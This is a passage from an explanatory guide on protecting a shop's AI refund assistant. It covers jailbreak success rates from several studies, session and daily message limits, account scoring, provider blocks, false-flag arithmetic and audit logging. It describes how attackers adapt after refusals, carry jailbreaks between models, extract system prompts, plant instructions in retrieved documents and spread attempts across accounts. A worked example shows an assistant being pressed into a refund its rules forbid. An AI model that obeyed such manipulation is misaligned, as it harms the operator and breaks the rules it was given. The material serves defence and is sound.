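A real attacker can change the wording after each refusal, so *p* may rise during the search. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested an automated attacker on four open models, using 50 harmful requests. The attacker used the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. An attempt counted as a success if an automatic grader judged the answer to be at least a nearly complete set of harmful instructions.

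| Model | Success within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cap of ten attempts would have prevented more than half of the successful jailbreaks against the strongest of these models and none against the weakest. A tight message limit therefore can't make up for a cheap model that is easy to jailbreak.

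*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published jailbreak methods that work over a conversation. Each method was run on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions and then with at most ten. Against GPT-5, the lower limit reduced the success rates of three methods by 20 to 35 percentage points. The other two methods' rates changed by less than six points, and one of them rose slightly.

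Attackers can choose their method, so defenders need to plan for the most effective one. When Zhang and colleagues counted only successes that three graders agreed on, the best method against GPT-5 succeeded on 37.7 percent of requests with up to 50 interactions and 25.2 percent with ten, a reduction of about a third.

A limit of ten messages per session would probably achieve less, because a user who reaches it can open a new session. The smaller allowance in the test also prevented the attacker from starting again after a failure, so the result is closer to the effect of a limit of ten messages in total.

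Some of the apparent advantage of long conversations may come from having more attempts. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 86 percent of the time within five turns, compared with 35 percent in a single turn. But if five independent attempts each had a 35 percent chance, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time. That figure would be lower for real requests, which differ in difficulty, so the conversation may still have helped, though the comparison doesn't show by how much.

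The difference affects which limit an operator should tighten, because shortening sessions helps only if the earlier turns themselves make the model easier to jailbreak.

### Cisco's test and the five-turn claim

In *Proprietary Problems*, a larger comparison published by the network company Cisco in May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service. They sent 30,090 single-turn prompts, 2,006 to each model, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for multi-turn attacks. These rates are shares of attacks that succeeded, so they don't measure how often a request eventually got a harmful answer.

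| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. An operator that compares models only on single prompts would miss this. Amazon's three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts.

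The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Conley and Chang present their comparison as descriptive, not causal. They also tested the models without the instructions and filters that an operator would add.

The two Grok rows are easier to interpret because only one setting differs between them. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. That is a larger drop than any method in *MT-JailBench* showed when its limit fell from 50 interactions to ten. The studies used different models and attacks, but an operator should probably check such settings before shortening sessions.

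To choose a session limit from these results, an operator would need to know how many turns the attacks took. The Cisco report doesn't give this number or a maximum. It gives an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, but not how many messages each attack contained.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Cisco's report mentions five turns only when describing other people's research. One of those studies reported success rates above 90 percent within five turns, and another found that vulnerability rose by 71 percent after five-turn conversations. A Cisco blog post about the report also attributes the second result to outside research.

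The Journal may have taken the figure from an interview or a separate demonstration, so the claim could be true, but the published study doesn't support it. The Next Web's headline also puts the 88 percent figure next to bioweapon queries, although that figure covers attacks on many subjects. Even a confirmed five-turn result wouldn't show that a four-turn limit was safe, because some of the attacks might have worked sooner.

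### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Microsoft tried very short chat sessions in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, though this usually took a lot of prompting.

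On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Users had to start a new topic after the fifth turn, which cleared the earlier conversation. The company said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It described the original problem as "a handful of cases" and said many users had asked for longer chats. By 1 June the limits had reached 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

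The six-turn limit probably affected more people than Microsoft's first figures suggest. A spokesperson told Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, that 90 percent of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1 percent had 55 or more. That leaves about one session in ten with at least 15 messages, which is more than seven turns even if the count includes the chatbot's replies.

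The Microsoft case is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Long sessions had gone wrong without a jailbreak, and Microsoft introduced the message limit to keep them from confusing the model. The case makes it plausible that a model can follow its instructions less reliably in a long conversation, which an attacker could exploit. But Microsoft's announcements gave no failure rates from before and after the change, and the company treated the limit as something to relax as the model improved.

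### Jailbreaks found somewhere else

All these limits can make a jailbreak harder to find only if the attacker searches for it inside the product they want to misuse. FAR.AI's team found its jailbreaks through the providers' APIs. Somebody who has found one that way, or copied one from a website, can send it as the first message to any product that uses the same model, and it uses up only one message of the operator's limit.

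A jailbreak developed against one model can also work on others. *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 attacks that had fully succeeded against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five commercial models, each as a single request. The attacks drew seriously harmful answers from GPT-4o mini 90 percent of the time, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 70 percent, from Claude Opus 4.7 17.5 percent, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 15 percent. Choosing a resistant model clearly helps against such attacks, but even a limit of one message per session would not have stopped any of them.

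Those tests used developer interfaces, which give the sender more control over the input's format than a chat window does. An operator can withhold that control by accepting only the user's new message and keeping the rest of the conversation on its own server. In a separate comparison on the four open models, putting the same material into one ordinary message lowered the average success rate from 97.5 to 73.5 percent. For the most harmful answers, the rate fell from 90 to 29 percent.

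By contrast, *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single messages and found that they often worked as well as the originals or better. The two results differ on how much condensing weakens an attack, but in both, many attacks still worked in a single message. An attacker can use a long conversation to find an attack that works, then carry it out in a short one.

The shop's refund rule may be somewhat harder to attack with a ready-made message, because it exists only in the shop's instructions, and an outsider who doesn't know them can't practise on an exact copy. But attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions. In Cisco's tests, 41 percent of 75 multi-turn attacks that tried this succeeded.

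A short session limit does nothing against single-message jailbreaks, but it can stop an attack that needs more turns than the limit allows, provided nobody has condensed the attack. It can also slow the search for a jailbreak, because the attacker has to repeat the set-up in each new session. Under a daily cap of 50 messages, an attacker can make only ten complete attempts a day with a method that needs five turns.

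The shop should therefore base the session length on how many messages an honest complaint takes. Cutting sessions from 20 messages to six would interrupt the eight-message complaint mentioned earlier but would not affect a customer who arrives with a working jailbreak.

A daily limit is more useful against someone who is still searching for a jailbreak. At 50 messages a day, a search that takes 500 attempts lasts ten days instead of perhaps one evening, unless the customer has several accounts. The delay gives the shop time to notice the refusals and block the customer.

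## Do account blocks work against persistent attackers?

A customer who searches for a jailbreak inside the shop's assistant will get repeated refusals, and the shop can tighten that customer's limits as the refusals accumulate. Each time a filter flags a message as suspicious, the software adds a point to the customer's score, and higher scores bring harsher restrictions. The shop might use the following steps, with each point expiring after 30 days.

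| Points | Step | What changes for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delay | The shop holds each refund for 24 hours |
| 3 | Lower allowance | 10 messages a day instead of 50, and one refund instead of three |
| 5 | Suspension | No assistant for a week, with employees handling any complaint |
| 8 | Block | No assistant until an employee has reviewed the account |

The mild steps come first because two flags don't show whether a customer is cheating or just worded a complaint badly. An honest customer will hardly notice a 24-hour hold. The lower allowance slows a dishonest customer's search, and the suspension gives losses less time to build up, even if it takes effect when nobody is at work.

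An account block works only if the customer's score rises high enough before the jailbreak succeeds. Once a customer finds a message that gets past both the model and the filter, the refusals stop and the flags may stop too. A customer who brings a working jailbreak from elsewhere starts with no points and may never get any, so only the fixed caps limit what that customer can take.

### LibreChat's violation scores

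LibreChat, an open-source chat program that organisations can run on their own servers, uses this kind of scoring system. According to LibreChat's *Automated Moderation*, most points come from exceeding a rate limit. Others come from signs of automation, such as a request sent from outside a browser.

By default, most scored violations add one point, but a non-browser request adds 20. Each time the score reaches a multiple of 20, the software ends the user's sessions and bans both the account and its IP address for two hours. A single request from a script is therefore enough for a ban, while a person who sends messages too fast has to do it 20 times. Colleagues who share an office connection can lose access too.

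The score returns to zero after an hour without a violation. An administrator can make scores permanent, but the software would then ban someone every 20 weeks for exceeding a limit once a week. The one-hour reset avoids this but lets a patient user stay below the threshold. Someone who causes 19 violations, waits an hour and starts again can cause more than 400 a day without a ban. The shop's 30-day expiry allows far fewer, at four flagged messages a month.

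LibreChat's default bans also don't get longer with repeat violations. A user who waits out the two-hour ban without causing another violation returns with a score of zero, and their next ban also lasts two hours.

Jailbreak attempts don't affect the score. An administrator can have OpenAI's moderation service screen messages before they reach the model, but LibreChat only rejects the flagged ones, so a user could keep sending them up to the ordinary message limit. In LibreChat's example settings, excess tool calls are also rejected without adding to the score. An operator running an agent should probably set them to add to the score, because repeated attempts to exceed a tool limit are better evidence of misuse than fast typing.

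### OpenAI's restrictions on users and organisations

A provider may restrict the same customer independently of the operator. OpenAI restricts both end users and the organisations that hold API accounts.

Under the November 2026 version of OpenAI's general rules, the first measure against an end user who may be violating policy is a delay. Products often *stream* a reply, showing the words as the model writes them, but OpenAI can hold back the stream while it runs additional checks. The user then receives the reply only if it passes. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

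If OpenAI is highly confident that there was a violation, it blocks the user's *safety identifier*, a stable pseudonymous code that the operator sends with every request to show which end user sent it. Every later request to GPT-5 with that code returns an error, and OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an identifier.

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

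OpenAI's separate rules for cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity checks* (version of 25 November 2026), cover models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Both sets of rules mention seven days, but the figure means something different in each.

| | General rules | Cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that can lead to a user block | Risky or suspicious biology or chemistry | Suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold |
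| Action against one user | Delayed replies, then a block that OpenAI cannot lift | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings |
| Action against the organisation | Error and warning email, then loss of access | Temporary loss of access |
| Meaning of the seven days | Usual time the organisation has to stop the requests | Length of the restriction, unless an appeal ends it sooner |

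An operator that confuses them might ignore a warning under the general rules because it expects the problem to end by itself after a week, and then lose access to the model.

These measures are unlikely to protect the shop's money. A request to refund an undamaged plate involves no biology, chemistry or hacking, so the shop has to keep its own score for breaches of its rules. But the shop could lose access to its assistant if a customer uses it to ask about pathogens.

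### Why one user can cost everybody the service

If the shop sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI can't tell the shop's customers apart, because all their requests come through the same API account. It can't block the customer who asks about breaking into networks without blocking the rest, and under the cybersecurity rules it may temporarily revoke access for the entire organisation. If the shop does send identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the affected user alone.

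Sending user identifiers takes little work. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to *hash* the username or email address, which means converting it into a code that can't be directly reversed. Hashing a random customer number is better than hashing an email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, so an operator can leave them out and notice no difference until something goes wrong.

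The shop also has to use the same code for a customer across all its assistants and sessions. OpenAI does not carry identifiers over between its APIs or between sessions, so the shop has to send the code again if the customer moves from the chat assistant to a voice assistant. For operators that use several providers, Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary service that forwards one code to OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic and keeps it attached if a request is redirected to another provider.

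For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID. This protects other visitors but hardly restrains the blocked one, who can start a new session and get a new ID.

User identifiers reduce the risk to the organisation, but OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. It asks operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. One person with ten accounts appears to OpenAI as ten users with few violations each, but all the violations count against the organisation.

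A wrongful block is hard to undo. People with their own OpenAI accounts can appeal a warning, suspension or closure, according to OpenAI's help pages. Under the general API rules, however, an appeal could not restore a blocked identifier. The shop could issue the customer a new code, but to OpenAI that would look the same as a blocked user returning under a new account. The shop should therefore contact OpenAI first.

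### How many flags should lead to a suspension?

Every filter flags some innocent messages. Suppose that the shop's filter wrongly flags a share *f* of honest messages, that an honest customer sends *n* messages a month, and that the errors are independent. The chance that this customer collects at least three flags in a month is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* − *nf*(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1) − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*f*²(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 2).

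The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, exactly one flag and exactly two flags. If the shop has 10,000 honest customers, a rule that suspends anyone with three flags would suspend this many of them each month.

| Messages per customer | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | fewer than 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 141 | 794 |
| 300 | 36 | 1,908 | 5,779 |

If each customer sends 100 messages, a filter that wrongly flags one message in 100 will get about one honest customer in 13 suspended. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only two honest customers in the whole shop will be suspended. The drop is so large because it takes three errors to suspend a customer. People who use the assistant most are the most likely to be wrongly suspended, since they send enough messages to reach three errors sooner.

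Attackers are rare, so wrongful suspensions can easily outnumber correct ones. If the rule suspends all 20 customers who are searching for a jailbreak but also suspends 794 honest customers, more than 97 percent of the suspensions are wrongful.

A higher threshold blocks fewer honest customers but gives an attacker more attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, a 50 percent chance of being flagged, and a 49 percent chance of failing unnoticed. Of the attempts that either work or are flagged, 50 in 51 are flagged. The chance of success before the *m*th flag is therefore 1 − (50/51)^*m*. The next table compares thresholds, assuming that each honest customer sends 100 messages and that 1 percent of those are falsely flagged.

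| Flags before suspension | Honest customers suspended, of 10,000 | Attacker's chance per account | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,340 | 2% | 51 |
| 3 | 794 | 6% | 17 |
| 5 | 34 | 9% | 11 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 18% | 6 |

Raising the threshold from three flags to five spares 760 honest customers a month, while the attacker's chance of success on one account rises by less than four percentage points. With these figures, five is the better threshold for a suspension, and the shop can still impose a delay or a lower allowance after fewer flags. An employee could also read the flagged messages before each suspension, since there would be only about 54 cases a month, 34 of them honest customers and perhaps 20 attackers.

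The choice depends on how well the filter recognises attacks. If it flags 10 percent of attempts instead of 50, the attacker has a 38 percent chance of succeeding before the fifth flag.

Real errors also cluster on the same users. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and a person who does such work will ask similar questions every day. In August 2026 a software developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, about a warning for what the developer called completely normal work, such as login systems, exports and backups. The post gives only one side, so an outsider can't tell whether the warning was justified. But the developer's main complaint was that the reply to an appeal did not identify the prompt responsible, which left no way to avoid the next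 flag.

Somebody in that position could reach five flags in an afternoon, although the calculation above makes this look almost impossible. The shop could count at most one flag per conversation, but an attacker could then make many attempts in one conversation and receive only one flag. Human review is probably the better remedy, because a person who reads all five messages together can often see that they are about the same harmless problem.

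Appeals give only a rough idea of how often blocks are wrong. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and received 52,000 appeals. It reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the appeals and 0.1 percent of the bans. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Most banned users never appealed, and some may have found it easier to open another account.

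### What another account costs

Under the five-flag rule, the attacker in the example needs 11 accounts on average. The search still takes 100 attempts on average, as it would without blocks, and the attacker only has to divide them among more accounts. If each account takes an email address and two minutes to set up, creating them adds 22 minutes. LibreChat's default limit of five registrations an hour from one internet address would stretch the setup to about two hours.

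Organised groups replace accounts on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's developer regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

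Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and a customer who wants a free plate won't maintain thousands of identities. Account blocks will deter most attackers if opening another account takes more money or effort than the jailbreak is worth. An operator can make this more likely by tying its limits to something harder to replace than an email address.

| What the limit follows | What a fresh start costs the attacker | What the limit costs honest users |
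|---|---|---|
| Session | A click | Having to explain a problem again |
| Account | An email address and a few minutes | Registration, and loss of access after a wrongful block |
| Device | Another device, or the effort of disguising the old one | Tracking, and blocks for what others did on a shared computer |
| Payment method | Another card | Exclusion of people who have no card or won't give one |
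| Organisation | A new business account, with whatever checks that involves | Loss of service for every colleague |

OpenAI advises generally requiring users to register and log in. It says linking the service to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Payment cards are a weaker barrier to organised groups. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual cards, and Anthropic also reports networks that pay with stolen cards.

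A limit on an organisation works best when the organisation can act on a warning. A company that buys an office assistant for its staff can find the employee responsible and stop the misuse within a week. Users of a public chatbot don't get access through an employer, so the operator has to find and stop the misuse itself.

One account can have several users. Anthropic found attackers who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks, and blocking such a key also cuts off the company that owns it. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, so a score for that account would have combined the conduct of all of them.

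For refunds, counting paid orders would work better than counting any of these. A new account has no orders, so a cheat has to buy something before the assistant can issue a refund. The shop could also allow new customers only one automatic refund in their first month and send any further request to an employee. More accounts would still increase the damage, but each would add at most $50. An honest new customer whose second parcel also arrives broken would have to wait for an employee to review the request.

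There is no comparable check on harmful text. A new account can ask for dangerous instructions as easily as an old one, unless the operator sets lower usage limits for new accounts or restricts sensitive functions to verified customers.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

A defender can also compare messages with one another instead of judging each one alone. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search for a way past two of the strongest classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags. The accounts used were exempt from bans. If ordinary accounts were banned after three flags, and only one query in 100 drew a flag, a search of 660,000 queries would use up 2,200 accounts. That is far more accounts than a lone customer would have, but fewer than in the account pools that Anthropic found.

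Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that grouping similar queries does not reliably stop repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers can adapt. Khilar (2026) studied attempts to copy a model rather than jailbreak it in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, and found that monitors judging each account separately miss activity spread over many accounts. Khilar also found that comparing accounts can reveal this activity unless the attackers closely imitate ordinary users.

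The shop can link accounts by delivery address, payment card and past orders, as well as by the wording of messages. Suppose three accounts with the same delivery address collect two flags each in one week. None reaches the suspension threshold of five, but together they have six. The shop could add up the flags of linked accounts and suspend all three.

Honest people share addresses too. If 30 honest customers in a student residence each send 100 messages a month, a false-flag rate of 1 percent would produce about 30 flags a month across their accounts. An employee should therefore check whether linked accounts belong to one person before the shop suspends them together.

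## What must the audit log record?

An employee who reviews a suspended customer can work only with what the shop has stored. Suppose the only record of the first wrongful refund is the payment software's entry for $50 for a serving plate, order 70412, at 8:40 in the evening. At least four events could explain that entry. The customer may have lied about the plate, so that the assistant followed its rules but relied on false information. The customer may have jailbroken the assistant. Somebody else may have planted an instruction in material that the assistant read. Or the assistant may have made a mistake that nobody tried to cause.

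The audit log must contain enough for the employee to tell four cases apart, because the shop should respond differently to each. If the customer lied, the shop could ask for photographs next time. If the customer found a jailbreak, the shop should block them before the refunds add up. If there was a prompt injection, it should leave the customer alone and look for whoever wrote the instruction. If the assistant simply made a mistake, the shop should correct the assistant's instructions.

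### From questions to fields

The employee wants to know who asked, in which session, what the model received, what it answered, what the customer saw, what the model did in other systems and which safeguards were triggered. Microsoft (2026) recommends a similar order in a post introducing its playbook for investigating its own AI products. Investigators first establish who used the system, when and through which service. They then check which files and data it reached, and only after that look at warnings such as a suspected prompt injection. This order makes sense because a warning is hard to interpret until the investigator knows what the user was doing.

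The log needs a user code and a session code to show who made each request and in which session. If the shop sends the provider a safety identifier, it already has a suitable user code. The user code must stay the same across sessions because a malicious user can collect parts of a harmful result in separate interactions and combine them elsewhere, as *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out. If people can use a feature without logging in, the user code may not identify a person. TechInformed, reporting on Microsoft's playbook, notes that this makes activity harder to attribute.

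Every event needs a sequence number as well as a timestamp. The assistant and the payment software may run on machines whose clocks differ by a few seconds, so a log with only timestamps could wrongly show the refund going out before the model looked up the order.

The customer's message is only a small part of what the model receives. For each turn, the shop's software combines the new message with the shop's written instructions (the *system prompt*), descriptions of the available tools, the earlier turns, any documents it has retrieved, and anything it saved from previous sessions. Any of these can change the model's answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what investigators need after an agent causes harm, describes a log of every component's inputs and outputs, including those of the filters.

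Saving the whole input at every turn wastes space, because each input repeats the conversation so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the inputs for *n* turns contain *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns' worth of text. For a session of 20 turns, that is 210, more than ten times the length of the conversation. The shop can instead save each piece of text once and list, for every turn, which pieces the model received and in what order. A version number is enough for the system prompt, provided the shop keeps all the old versions. An order record or a delivery note may change the next day, so the software has to save the text as the model received it. If the software summarises old turns to shorten the input, it has to save the summary too.

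The log should record both the model's original output and what the customer saw, because a filter may have removed a sentence or replaced the whole answer. If the software streams replies, the customer may have read part of an answer before the filter withdrew it, so the log should also record how much appeared on the screen.

For each tool call, the log must record the *arguments*, which are the details the model filled in, such as the order number and the amount. It must also record the result, because a model can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment software has rejected it.

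The audit log should record a filter's verdict on every message, including those it lets through. If the log contains only alarms, a missing alarm could mean that the filter found nothing or that it wasn't working.

### One record for one wrongful refund

The record below covers the turn in which the customer first succeeded. It assumes the shop has adopted the limits of 50 messages and three refunds a day, and the points score for flagged messages. The last column shows what the employee might be unable to work out if only that field were missing.

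| Field | Entry | What the shop loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| User code | C-20817 | Which account to block |
| Session and turn | Session S-5521, turn 17 | Whether refusals came before the success |
| Times, in order | (1) message received, 20:40:07; (2) order looked up, 20:40:09; (3) refund sent, 20:40:12; (4) reply shown, 20:40:15 | When the harm began, and whether the lookup came before the refund |
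| System prompt | Version 31 | Whether the refund rule was in force |
| Earlier conversation | Turns 1 to 16, not shortened | Which earlier messages could still affect the answer |
| Retrieved documents | Courier's note, full text: "Handed to customer, box intact" | Whether somebody had planted an instruction |
| Memory | None | Whether a previous session affected this one |
| Customer's message | Full text, 140 words | Whether the customer lied or got the model to break the rule |
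| Model and settings | Model name and dated version, randomness setting, tools available | Whether the model now in use is the one that failed |
| Raw output | Two tool calls and a reply of 31 words | Whether a filter removed anything |
| Displayed output | The same reply, shown in full | What the customer read |
| Tool arguments | Look up order 70412; refund order 70412, $50, reason "damaged" | What the model asked the other systems to do |
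| Tool results | "Delivered, no damage reported"; "Paid" | What the lookup returned, and whether the money went out |
| Filter verdicts | Message: score 0.31, alarm at 0.50, passed; reply: passed | Whether the filter missed the message or never ran |
| State of the limits | Messages: 17 of 50; refunds: 1 of 3; points: 1 | Whether the counters were working |

The customer's message would be the worst part of this turn to lose. The refund call gives "damaged" as the reason, so without the message, the customer would appear to have lied about a plate. In the full text, the customer never mentions damage, and the model supplied the word.

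Even with the message, turn 17 could be a clumsy request that the model handled badly. But the employee can use the session code to find the 16 earlier turns, in which the customer kept rewording the same request and the assistant kept refusing it, so an innocent mistake is unlikely.

The log should record the version number of the system prompt because the prompt may be edited after an incident. If the shop tightens its refund rule the morning after the incident, an employee who investigates a week later and reads only the current prompt would judge the refund by a rule that didn't exist at 8:40.

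The log must record the state of the limits so that investigators can work out how a customer exceeded a cap. If six refunds went out in one night under a cap of three, the counter values in the six records would show whether the cause was a midnight reset or separate counters.

The log must also record which message each filter verdict applies to. The developer who complained on OpenAI's forum about an unexplained warning couldn't find out which prompt had caused it. The shop's employees would have the same problem if they could see only a customer's total points.

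Which fields matter most depends on the harm. The filter didn't change the reply in this turn, so the shop would lose little by saving only one copy. In a case like GAO's, where the information itself was the harm, the displayed output would matter most, and there might be no tool calls.

### Why running the prompt again is no substitute

The audit log must record the model's outputs as well as its inputs. Engineers can reproduce many ordinary software faults by repeating the input that caused them, but Microsoft warns in its advice on AI incidents that a prompt that produces a harmful answer today may produce a different one tomorrow.

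Suppose the customer's message produces a refund once in 100 attempts on average. If the shop sent it to a test copy of the assistant 100 times, it would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no refund, and it might then clear a customer who had in fact jailbroken the assistant. Even a refund on the 60th attempt would show only that the message can work, and the shop needs to know what the assistant did at 8:40.

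Rerunning the prompt helps even less when the harmful output is text. Repeating a request for dangerous instructions ten times may produce ten different answers, and none of them shows which details the user read.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of reconstructing agents' actions from logs, tried to test the cause of an incident by repeating the task with and without a suspected input. Only one case was suitable. The incident didn't recur in two runs without the input, but it didn't recur in two unchanged runs either, so the comparison couldn't show whether the input was the cause. More runs might have reproduced the incident, but an investigator can't know in advance how many that would take.

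The model may also have changed, because a provider can withdraw a version or alter its safeguards without changing the model's name. For example, anyone who repeated a June 2026 prompt on Claude Fable 5 in July would have tested a product that Anthropic had since repaired.

Reruns can still show whether a weakness persists and how often a message works. The shop needs the complete input and the settings to rerun a message, which is another reason to log them.

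### Microsoft's records without text

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Its audit log contains only metadata, such as the time and participants of an exchange, and not the text of the conversation. The following comparison uses the common fields that Microsoft lists in its documentation.

| Question | What the audit record contains |
|---|---|
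| Who asked, and when? | User, time, region and the program in use |
| In which session? | Codes for the conversation and its messages |
| What did the model receive? | References to the files, emails and other resources it used, but not the text of the prompt |
| What did it answer? | A code for the response, but no text |
| What did the user see? | No separate record |
| What did it do elsewhere? | Whether it read, created or modified each resource, and whether that succeeded |
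| Which safeguards reacted? | A jailbreak flag for each prompt, an injection flag for each resource, and any policy that restricted access |

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from 13 December 2023. At 17:12, an administrator used Copilot in Word with a document called AboutElephants.docx open. The record contains one code for the prompt and one for the response. These codes do not show whether the administrator asked for a summary, a translation or something that Copilot should have refused.

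The jailbreak flag in the current format is of limited help to investigators. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook treats the flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack, so an investigator still has to read the prompt. SharonNakibly (2025) explains in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* that Copilot automatically blocks the malicious prompts it detects, so many flags probably mark failed attempts. A successful jailbreak is more likely to be among the unflagged prompts, where an investigator has less reason to look.

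In an online Q&A about Copilot, Microsoft (2023) asked customers whether administrators should have a log of every prompt. One customer objected on privacy grounds and wrote, "I would just want to see a log that Billy accessed Salaries."

In *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Soto gives two reasons for the final design. Prompts can contain confidential or personal information that a general log would expose to administrators, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest it. Soto adds that the log also leaves out the text of emails and Teams chats. Soto works for Splunk, which sells log analysis software, so this is an outsider's account of Microsoft's reasons.

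Both reasons are sound, and metadata is enough to show that Billy opened the salaries file. But for the shop's refund, the log must also include what the customer wrote, because the employee can't otherwise tell a lie from a jailbreak.

Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses separately, in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's security blog. Investigators retrieve the text with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal and compliance inquiries. Microsoft says that for agents customers build in Copilot Studio, the audit event contains a code for the transcript, and a separate Microsoft tool tries to fetch the matching text.

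The text may still be missing when an investigator needs it. An organisation can set the retention period for Copilot conversations to zero days, and the transcript code then refers to text that no longer exists. Copilot can also save facts about a user as *memories* for later sessions. As davidrobbins notes, legal holds and retention policies don't preserve these memories. If a memory affected an answer and the user later deleted it, the investigator may not be able to recover the full input.

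Keeping the text elsewhere protects privacy only if administrators can't easily get around the separation. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* (2026), Microsoft 365 administrators can export diagnostic logs that contain prompts and responses, apparently without leaving an audit record.

Microsoft acknowledges in its advice on AI incidents that minimal logging and short retention protect users but leave less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. It advises organisations to resolve this conflict before an incident.

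The shop could copy Microsoft's separation and close the gaps in it. Codes, times, refund amounts, filter verdicts and counters would go into a log that several employees can search. Conversations, retrieved documents and memories would go into a more restricted store, and the turn code would link the two. An employee could then find suspicious refunds without reading any conversations, and open only the conversations behind refunds that need explaining.

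### Telling a jailbreak from a prompt injection

When a courier plants an instruction that triggers a refund, the log records the refund under the customer's code. An employee who sees only the code and the refund may block the customer instead of the courier.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes a test for *indirect* prompt injection, the kind that arrives through outside material. Let *S* be the set of sources behind the input that caused an action, and *A* the set of sources with authority to direct the agent at that point. Let *H* be 1 if the action serves the user's original task and 0 if it does not. The action results from an indirect prompt injection if

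*S* contains a source outside *A*, and *H* = 0.

Both conditions have to hold. An instruction in a document doesn't prove an injection by itself, since the model may have ignored it.

| What happened | Who wrote the instruction | Does the refund serve the stated request? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer presses for a refund on an intact plate until the assistant gives in | Customer | Yes | Jailbreak |
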